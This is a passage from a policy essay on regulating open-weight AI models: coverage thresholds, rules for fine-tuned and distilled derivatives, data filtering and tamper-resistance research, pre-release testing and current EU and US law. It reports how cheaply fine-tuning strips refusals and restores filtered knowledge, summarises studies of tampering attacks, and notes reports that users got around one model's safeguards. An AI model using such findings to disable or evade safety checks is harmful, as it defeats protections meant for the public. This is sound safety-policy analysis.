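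A capability trigger is also circular, since somebody must test a model to find out whether the law requires testing. It would probably be sensible to give every model above a low compute threshold a short set of tests, and use the results to decide which ones need a full review. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have let Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 through without a test, so the threshold for open-weight models would have to be well below that. Regulators would still need to lower it every year or two, but if they set it too low, each extra developer would face a few tests rather than a licence application.

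### The size of the developer

California and New York use a $500 million revenue threshold because revenue is easy to check for a company that publishes accounts, and because the threshold spares universities and start-ups. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that Anthropic's combination of compute and money thresholds would cover only a small number of companies. If the bill Sacks criticised keeps that combination, his worry about start-ups is much weaker, at least until they grow.

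But a developer's income is a poor guide to what people can do with a model whose weights it has published. Companies that publish weights often earn less from a model than those that sell access to one, because rivals can host the same model and users can run it themselves. Anthropic's alternative test, spending of over $1 billion a year on research and development, would cover a rich laboratory with few sales, but not a small one that spent $11 million on chips and published a dangerous model. A large company could also have a smaller partner release the weights. California guards against this by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates, but that doesn't help if the partner is independent.

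Money is a reasonable trigger for expensive duties, such as running a permanent safety team, but a poor trigger for requiring permission to publish, because the harm from publishing depends on the model.

### Intended use

A trigger based on purpose works for an AI system with a single use, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission uses a form of it to exclude narrow models. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech or play chess would not count as general-purpose, even though it exceeds the threshold of 10^23.

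A regulator can learn much less from the purpose of a general model. A developer can honestly describe a model as a coding assistant, but someone who downloads it can still use it to write malicious software. The developer can also call it a research project. The AI Act exempts models used only for research before they reach the market, but uploading a model to a public repository normally counts as putting it on the market, even if it is free. However, the Act refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and a hobbyist or a university might argue that this excludes them.

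A developer can misrepresent a model's purpose more easily than its training data. Biden's order set a computing threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Such a model could escape the EU's rules for general-purpose models, since it produces neither language nor pictures. A licensing law meant to address biological risks would need a separate threshold like Biden's.

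### When a modifier becomes a developer

Most open-weight models are derivatives of a few originals, so a law has to specify whether people who modify a model count as developers. The AI Act doesn't. The European Commission treats a modifier as the model's provider, with a provider's legal duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

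The quick estimate of training compute shows how exceptional it would be for a modifier to reach the one-third threshold. If someone fine-tunes all of a model's weights, the "6 × weights" part is the same as in the original training, so one third of the compute means one third of the tokens. Qwen3-235B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the modifier would need more than 12 trillion. A company that fine-tunes the model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, uses 30 million tokens. The threshold is 400,000 times higher. The job takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, or a little over two hours' work for one H100, although the model is so large that the company would have to divide the work among several chips.

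If the modifier doesn't know how much computing went into the original model and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The lower figure is more than 8,000 times what the company in the example used.

The working test measures how much computing a modification uses, while the principle behind it concerns the modification's effect, which can be large even when little computing is used. Removing a model's safeguards, as someone had done to the copy of Qwen3-8B that Sokhansanj tested, plainly alters the risk but takes far less computing than the one-third threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications meet its criterion at present and says it may revise the criterion. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been no stricter on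 small changes, because it covered a fine-tuned version of a regulated model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Leaving most modifiers out does keep the regulator's workload manageable. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face by July 2025. A narrower rule might cover anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result. That would target the right people, but they could post under false names, and the law would reach only those who didn't. The Commission justifies its one-third line partly by saying that the original developer can't be expected to foresee the risks of larger modifications, which implies that it should foresee the risks of smaller ones. A licensing regime built on the same line would have to judge each original model together with everything that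 people could easily turn it into.

Distillation falls under different rules, because the new model doesn't reuse the parent model's weights. In the EU, whoever trains the new model counts as its provider if it passes 10^23 operations, and the systemic-risk presumption applies above 10^25. The computing used to train the parent doesn't count. For example, a parent might take 10^26 operations to train and use 100 billion weights on each token. Using it to generate a trillion tokens of private training data, at about two operations per weight per token, would add 2 × 10^23 operations to the new model's total. Training a new model with 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, including those, would add another 1.8 × 10^24. The total would be 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the systemic-risk threshold, even though the new model may have picked up much of what made the parent worth regulating.

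A company that distils its own model may find this harder, because the Commission treats the original developer's later work as part of the same model, but an outsider does not face this problem. New York's legislators tried to address outsiders in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. On the assumptions used above, the model in the example would cost about $2.2 million, which is below that threshold.

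## Writing a technical standard for a model anyone can modify

Once a law has defined which models it covers, it has to specify what their developers must do. Some requirements concern the developer's process, such as leaving certain material out of the training data. The developer finishes this work before release, so a regulator can check it once, and later changes to a copy don't affect whether the developer complied. Other requirements concern the model's behaviour, such as refusing to help make a nerve agent, and a model can be relied on to meet these only while nobody changes it. Behaviour standards work for aircraft because owners need approval to alter an aircraft and inspectors can examine it, whereas someone who downloads a model can alter it at home without approval or inspection.

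In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) survey safeguards that might suit open-weight models. They conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any of them, so a developer can only hope to make harmful changes laborious. Some requirements make those changes much more laborious than others do.

| Requirement | What a regulator can check at release | What remains in a modified copy |
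|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Whether the model refuses a set of test requests | Nothing, if someone has removed them |
| Separate filters on requests and answers | Whether the developer supplies them | Nothing, unless the user chooses to run them |
| Filtered training data | The developer's records and the model's test scores | Ignorance of the topic, until someone teaches it |
| Resistance to tampering | How much further training testers need to undo a safeguard | Protection up to that amount of training |
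| Marked outputs | Whether a detector finds the mark | Often nothing, even after routine changes |
| Usage monitoring | Whether the developer monitors its own service | Nothing |
| Shutdown ability | Whether the developer can stop its own service | Nothing |

### Refusals and separate filters

A standard could easily require models to refuse harmful requests, since most developers already train them to do so and a regulator could test this with a list of questions. But people can remove refusals from published weights cheaply and with little expertise. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with every safeguard deliberately removed. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. Most people who want such a version therefore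 need no expertise, because someone else has already made one.

Some developers also publish separate programs, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A company running a customer-service chatbot has good reason to use one, but someone who wants harmful answers can leave it off. A law could sensibly require developers to supply these filters, though it couldn't make private users run them.

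### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers may do better to remove dangerous material before training, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data, and varied only the filtering. The strict filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and let many of them back in. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

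The researchers tested the models on questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test, about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. They didn't test whether the models could help anyone make a weapon. WMDP-Bio was easy to game because always picking the longest of the four answers got 46% right. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no decline in the models' unrelated abilities.

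The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps (updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training. The researchers also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid the safeguards added after training but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

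The filtered models could still answer the questions, though, when the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and trained the model further. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can find such papers could read them without a model. That is true of experts, but a novice might need the model to explain them.

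Filtering training data also seems to work for keeping knowledge out of a model, but not for preventing general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while a model can be abusive without precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where the skills for attack and defence overlap. This matters for any standard written now, because hacking is the danger Amodei considers already real.

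In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a finer filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model could match their largest token-filtered model at predicting medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead raised that fraction to about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, but did not noticeably decline in other subjects.

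Those factors measure how little a model learned, not how hard it is to teach later. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared both kinds of filter in models with about a billion weights. The model with token filtering needed only about twice as much further training to catch up on medical text as the one with document filtering.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on a type of specialised biological model that regulators might well want to license. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but performed about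 as well as before on other proteins. Most of the decline was in one family of viruses, the retroviruses, and predictions for some other families barely changed. A developer could therefore follow a rule to "filter out viral proteins" and still publish a model that handles some viruses about as well as an unfiltered one.

The same can happen with language models. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, though other teams had succeeded with smaller models. A regulator should therefore check the finished model's abilities as well as the developer's procedure. It would also need access to the developer's records to confirm that the filtering took place. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a developer trained a model in a certain way, but they require too much computing to be practical for large models.

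A process standard would still change what many developers do, or at least what they disclose. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, two of them in three sentences or fewer. None mentioned training to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after tampering. Other developers may have taken these steps without reporting them.

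### Making a finished model hard to change

Developers can also train a model to resist later changes. The best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make the attacks less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR as the first method to withstand rigorous attempts to break it, both when used to withhold knowledge about weapons and when used to keep the model refusing harmful requests.

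Later tests were much less encouraging. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best defences tested by other researchers last for several hundred training steps. The gap may be smaller than it seems, because one step can use many examples.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with 1 for a full and convincing answer, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model reached more than 0.74. A version of Llama 3 with TAR reached about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same model without it. The TAR version also got only about 18% of the general-knowledge questions right before any tampering,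 compared with 45% for the original. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from wrongly formatted answers and the rest from incorrect ones.

The team also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models it chose itself, and none withstood full-strength attacks. A defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but only against a deliberately weak attack. The tests covered refusals, not missing knowledge, so they aren't evidence against data filtering. But they are a good reason not to write a standard around a defence that only its inventors have tested. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that this kind of protection has fundamental limits and suggests that researchers look to cryptography or changes in how models are built.

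Glarou and Jaggi had more success by starting earlier. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and then, at regular intervals during the first stage of training, used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at medicine. The largest model, with about a billion weights, needed training on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after a method applied once training was complete. The model's general ability barely declined, although its performance in biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

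Even twenty times as much training is still a small amount. Training on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 operations (estimated as 6 × weights × tokens), which an H100 chip could do in under half a minute at half its top speed. However, the model remained worse at medical questions than the filtered one even after considerably more training than that. The table compares the main results with the computation used for the original training.

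| Study | What the researchers suppressed | Further training | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons, 6.9 billion weights | Withstood up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine, 1 billion weights | Undone by 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | Medicine, 1 billion weights | Undone by 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% |
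| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins, 3 billion weights | Undone by 14–24 × 10^18 operations | 0.2–0.4% |

Each team defined recovery differently, so the figures can't be used to rank the safeguards. By every team's figures, though, undoing the safeguard takes well under 1% of the computing used to train the original model. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at $47 to $79 for their largest protein model, and estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They treat training on 305 million tokens as enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas *Deep Ignorance* presents that amount as the most its models withstood.

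Larger models cost more to retrain, but not enough to change the conclusion. If 305 million tokens were enough to retrain Qwen3-235B, which uses about 22 billion weights on each token, the retraining would take about 4 × 10^19 operations. That is roughly $45 of chip time at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Using a hundred times as many tokens would cost about $4,500.

Data and skill may be bigger obstacles than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they expect a collection of truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. But how hard the data is to get depends on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues took their viral proteins from a public database, so anyone could get the data to restore that ability. And only one group needs to overcome these obstacles, because it can publish the retrained model for others to use.

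A standard could set a minimum level of resistance to tampering. It might require, for example, that expert testers with $10,000 to spend fail to restore a dangerous ability. The evidence so far suggests that developers of powerful models would be unlikely to meet this requirement, so in practice it would forbid publishing any model that would be dangerous without its safeguards. Developers could meet a much lower minimum, which would keep the ability from people with little money or skill, at least until someone shared a retrained copy.

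### Marking outputs and monitoring use

Some lawmakers want AI-generated text and images to carry a hidden mark that software can detect. The program that chooses each word as the model writes can add the mark, but users of an open-weight model can run a different program. Developers can also train the mark into the weights, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such a mark can become undetectable after common changes, such as fine-tuning or storing the weights with less precision to save memory. People make both changes for ordinary reasons, so a user who only wanted a model to fit on a laptop could lose the mark without knowing it.

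Researchers have had some success working out from the weights whether one model derives from another. This could help a regulator trace a harmful derivative to its parent. The technique works less well when someone has merged several models, and mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons.

No technical standard can let a developer see what people do with copies of a model on their own machines. Sokhansanj proposes secure environments in which people could run local models, but someone planning a crime would not use one. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Özcan and colleagues report that, because open-weight models are so difficult to monitor after release, the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model. A regulator can check all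 of these at release.

### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, is the best-known attempt to require that developers be able to shut down their models. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and have a written safety plan that described when it would do so.

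The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and any copies and derivatives the developer controlled, so it didn't require the developer to stop copies on other people's computers. Earlier drafts were less clear about this, and legislators narrowed the duty after open-source developers objected.

Many users of open models rejected the idea altogether. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, and found that members regarded the bill's "kill switch" as incompatible with open release. The objection makes sense if the duty covers every copy, because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's machine and could comply only by withholding the weights.

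The objection fails against the final text, because an open-weight developer could have complied by being able to shut down its own training run and servers. But that requirement would have done nothing about published copies, which are the ones people worry about. A developer could not obey a shutdown rule that covered those copies.

A more serious problem for open release was SB 1047's requirement that developers take reasonable care to implement safeguards to prevent a model and its derivatives from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies and lightly fine-tuned ones, whoever held them. A developer that published weights would therefore have had to be ready to justify its precautions in light of what strangers might do to the model. The courts never had to decide how much care is reasonable when anyone can remove a model's refusals.

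A developer can keep the ability to shut a model down by giving users less than the full model. Casper and colleagues describe designs that keep part of the model on the developer's server, tie it to special hardware, or encrypt it so that users need the developer's help to run it. Current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and leading models have thousands of times more. More importantly, users couldn't run any of these models independently, so the models wouldn't be open-weight. The designs may be useful for a trial period before full release, while the developer can still decide against it.

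### What removable safeguards are still good for

Supporters of safety standards often reply that a law should require safeguards even if people can remove them, because most users never will. This is plausible, but we have little evidence on how many people use models without safeguards. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at more than three million a month. The hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed could each have a handful of users or a great many.

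Some people want models without safeguards, and many of them evidently don't plan to hurt anyone. Lee and colleagues found that forum members valued "uncensored" models for writing horror stories and for erotic role-play. One member compared a restricted model to a knife too dull to cut.

The supporters' reply is strongest for unintended harms, since ordinary businesses have no reason to remove safeguards against accidents. Safeguards can also protect a distressed person who asks a chatbot about self-harm, and may discourage someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse. For these harms, a safeguard that 95% of users keep is nearly as good as a permanent one.

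But some users will weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that a small amount of apparently harmless fine-tuning can weaken them without standard tests detecting it. Hossain and colleagues also found that models gave more harmful answers after training on harmless data. A standard aimed at accidents should therefore require developers to test their safeguards after ordinary fine-tuning and warn users about what they find. For dangerous knowledge, filtering the training data is the better protection, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked that knowledge after training on Wikipedia articles.

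The reply is much weaker for deliberate misuse, where the harm comes from the few people who do want the safeguards gone. Suppose a million people use a model and all but ten keep its safeguards. If one of those ten is trying to make a biological weapon, the safeguards everyone else kept won't stop that person. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

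Filtering the training data withstands modification somewhat better than refusals do, because removing a model's refusals doesn't restore the knowledge that was filtered out. Someone who downloads a well-filtered model with its refusals removed gets one that will answer harmful requests but lacks the knowledge to answer them well, until somebody publishes a retrained version. To find out how much protection filtering gives, a regulator would need skilled people to try to restore the missing knowledge before the developer publishes the weights.

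## Testing before release and refusing permission

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can require it to run more tests, change the model, delay the release or cancel it. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, so a licence for open weights is fully effective only before release, and the regulator has to finish all its testing by then.

A regulator can still restrict a closed model after its release. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that on 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released its closed model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using it. The department cited reports that people could get around the model's safeguards, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to let only US citizens use the model, so it switched the model off worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. If Anthropic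 had published the weights, it could not have switched off the copies people had already downloaded.

### From notice to release

China already checks models before release. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, a developer must show the Cyberspace Administration of China that a model meets the country's content rules before offering it to the public. A licence aimed at dangerous capabilities could follow similar steps:

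1. The developer tells the regulator that it plans to publish a model, and when.
2. It hands over the exact weights it means to publish, and expert testers examine both those and modified versions.
3. By a fixed deadline, the regulator approves the release, asks for changes or refuses.
4. An approved developer first offers the model through its own servers or to vetted users, and publishes the weights if nothing alarming turns up.

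Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 included something like the last step. The company launched the model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, so for 11 days it could still have decided to withhold them.

Open weights make it easier for a regulator to check that the model a developer releases is the one it submitted for testing. Testers can compute a hash of the submitted file, a short string that changes if even one weight does, and compare it with the hash of the published file. Outsiders can't make the same check on a closed model, because they never see the file the developer is running.

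The regulator also has to decide how long to test. More testing is worthwhile if it meets this condition:

**share of applications that are dangerous × extra chance of catching them × harm that a refusal prevents > cost of the delay**

In the earlier invented example, a quarter of would-be misusers had no alternative for six months, and misuse caused $100 million of damage a month. Refusing permission to release a dangerous model would therefore prevent $150 million of harm. Suppose that one application in fifty is for a dangerous model, and that another month of testing raises the chance of detecting the danger from 60% to 80%. The extra month is worth 0.02 × 0.2 × $150 million, or $600,000 per application, and delaying a popular model for a month could easily cost more than that. But if a quick screening test has already raised the estimated chance that a model is dangerous to one in three,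 the extra month is worth $10 million. A sensible regulator would screen every covered model within days and reserve the long tests for the few that look worrying.

### Testing what people could turn the model into

Testers of a closed model can examine it much as customers will use it, with its refusals, filters and account bans in place. Testers of an open-weight model have to assume that someone will remove all these safeguards and train the model further in the most dangerous subject. They also have to allow for better tools and training methods that appear later.

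People with their own copy can also keep trying. If a model succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts, a tester who allows five attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing it succeed, while someone who makes 367 attempts has a 97% chance. OpenAI estimated that its open-weight model gpt-oss would need that many attempts to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Repeated failures would alert the defenders of a live network, but nobody would notice them if someone were searching a program's code for flaws on a private machine.

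The test has to measure marginal risk by comparing the modified model with what people can already get. For a fair comparison, testers would have to modify the other open-weight models just as thoroughly. Comparing with closed models is less straightforward. An open-weight model that only matches a closed one may still add risk, because the closed model's developer can ban a user or block a request.

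### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure this kind of risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. The team made versions that no longer refused harmful requests and tried to make them as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

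They compared these versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most a determined user might get from it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
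|---|---|---|
| Practical biological know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Fixing problems in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
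| Hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological help available from open-weight models but wouldn't advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

The comparison probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was, because the team didn't modify the other open-weight models. The absolute scores may be too low, since the team had limited training data and gave the model fairly simple tools. The team also tested a near-final version of the model, which a regulator checking hashes would not accept. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran some of the biology tests, but OpenAI was judging its own product.

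The baseline also changed during the work. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after it had finished. A regulator would have the same problem, because someone could publish a stronger model between the test and the decision, so the regulator would have to update the comparison just before deciding.

Judging models only by marginal risk can let a series of small steps add up to a dangerous model, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a regulator approves any model that scores no more than four points above the best one already available. After ten such releases, the best available model could score 40 points higher without the regulator having refused any. An absolute limit would prevent this, but it would also lead the regulator to refuse models when equivalent ones were already free to download. The regulator needs both measures, because a refusal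 achieves most when it stops the first model to cross the limit.

The nearest equivalents in 2026 were the government assessments of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's report on Kimi K3.1 Pro came 34 days after Moonshot published the weights. It was useful to defenders but too late to inform a decision about release.

### What the law requires now

Neither the EU nor the three US states with laws for frontier models require a developer to get permission before publishing weights. The EU comes closest, because it can restrict a model's release after finding a problem.

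| Rule | Main duties | Treatment of open weights | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary general-purpose models | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Exempt from most documentation if the release meets the Act's open-source conditions | Mostly disclosure |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Testing, reducing risks, security and incident reports | No exemption from these duties | Market-access condition, without prior approval |
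| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report on each new model and incident reports | Covered | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Registration, a published safety framework and incident reports | Covered | Disclosure and registration |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Covered if the developer is large enough | Disclosure and auditing |
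| US federal review | Early government access, if the developer agrees | Apparently left out | Voluntary |

#### The European Union

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open licence and publish its weights, along with information about its design and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Cerqueira Da Costa reports that 97% of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. He also objects that developers declare for themselves that they qualify.

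The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce any serious risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. But many capable open-weight models, such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, fall below the compute threshold for this group. Unless the Commission designated them, their developers had no duty under these rules to test them for dangerous abilities.

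Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, August 2026). The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. These powers would be of little use once a model's weights are openly released, but the Act doesn't require developers to wait for the Commission's decision before release.

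#### The American states

California's SB 53 applies to open weights because its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new model, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but no official can refuse the release. A company that set a loose limit in its framework could report a serious risk and publish the weights the same day.

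SB 53 also contains a narrow version of the marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's open weights, to show that information is already available. This keeps developers from justifying a series of releases on the grounds that each adds only a little risk to the one before, though it can also count a risk that the release wouldn't increase.

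New York came closer to a ban. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version replaced that rule with duties closer to California's, although developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois added a requirement for annual independent audits, which Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the first in any state. Annual audits suit open weights poorly because a developer could train and publish several models between audits.

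These laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury noted a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

#### The federal review

The federal review began with an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention open weights, and it states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or publishing models.

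The framework that officials showed companies on 4 August excluded open-weight models. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it defined a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define the last two terms. It also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports much the same, citing three people familiar with the policy.

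These accounts come from unnamed sources, and the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition letter released the day before by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had urged the president to publish it. The reports also differ on the exclusion's scope. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes it as covering open-weight models made by US companies, while Axios and Politico mention no such limit. Officials told companies that they might include open models later, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

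Conner sees the framework as a licensing system in practice. Even cooperation doesn't guarantee a smooth release. HSF Kramer points out that Anthropic had shown the government its model beforehand and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but still faced export controls.

In a separate voluntary accord, six companies have since promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. One of the six is Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, so its auditor may examine some of those models, but none of the deadlines is tied to a model's release.

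### Should the review include open weights?

Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested two likely reasons for the exclusion, which the White House had not yet explained. One is that people can remove a model's safeguards, which would make a safety review "pretty toothless". This is a good objection to a review that only checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, but it is weak against a test like OpenAI's, which starts by removing the refusals.

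A review could give defenders a head start even without the power to refuse a release. The June order also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and it lets trusted partners use powerful models early to protect critical infrastructure. By leaving open weights out, the government gives up a month's warning before open-weight releases, when it is especially useful because the developer can't cut off attackers afterwards.

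The other likely reason is competition with China. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has said the administration wants to build American open-source models and make them the world's preferred choice. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks has championed open weights too. An industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) argues that people will judge American leadership in AI by whether the country builds a strong open ecosystem, not by a single frontier model.

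A review would hurt these companies by delaying their releases. Amazon's Ergo came out about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a 30-day wait would have added a third to that gap. But the exclusion may also hurt American open-weight developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some fear customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval, and that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Letting them volunteer for review would address this without delaying anyone else.

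Dahlkamp and colleagues mention that open models don't yet match the best American closed ones, but this doesn't justify excluding all open models from the review either. If the review covers only models above a set level of hacking ability, weaker open models will be left out anyway. The exclusion makes a difference only once an open model reaches that level.

MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing a model's weights should exempt it from testing. He wants Congress to make the review permanent, mandatory and publicly accountable, and to ban models that fail. He also thinks excluding open-weight models removes an incentive for China to cooperate, because the US could otherwise make compliance with its safety rules a condition of access to its market. Just Security's article proposes the same condition for open and closed models, and would let the regulator withdraw a model if later tests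 found a flaw.

MacCarthy is right that open-weight models need testing at least as much as closed ones. But his proposal combines a test with a ban. Testing is useful for almost any capable model, while a ban is useful only when would-be misusers can't easily find an equally capable model elsewhere. The government could start with the test, and then it would have evidence about how often refusing permission would have made a difference.

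### Releasing a model in tiers

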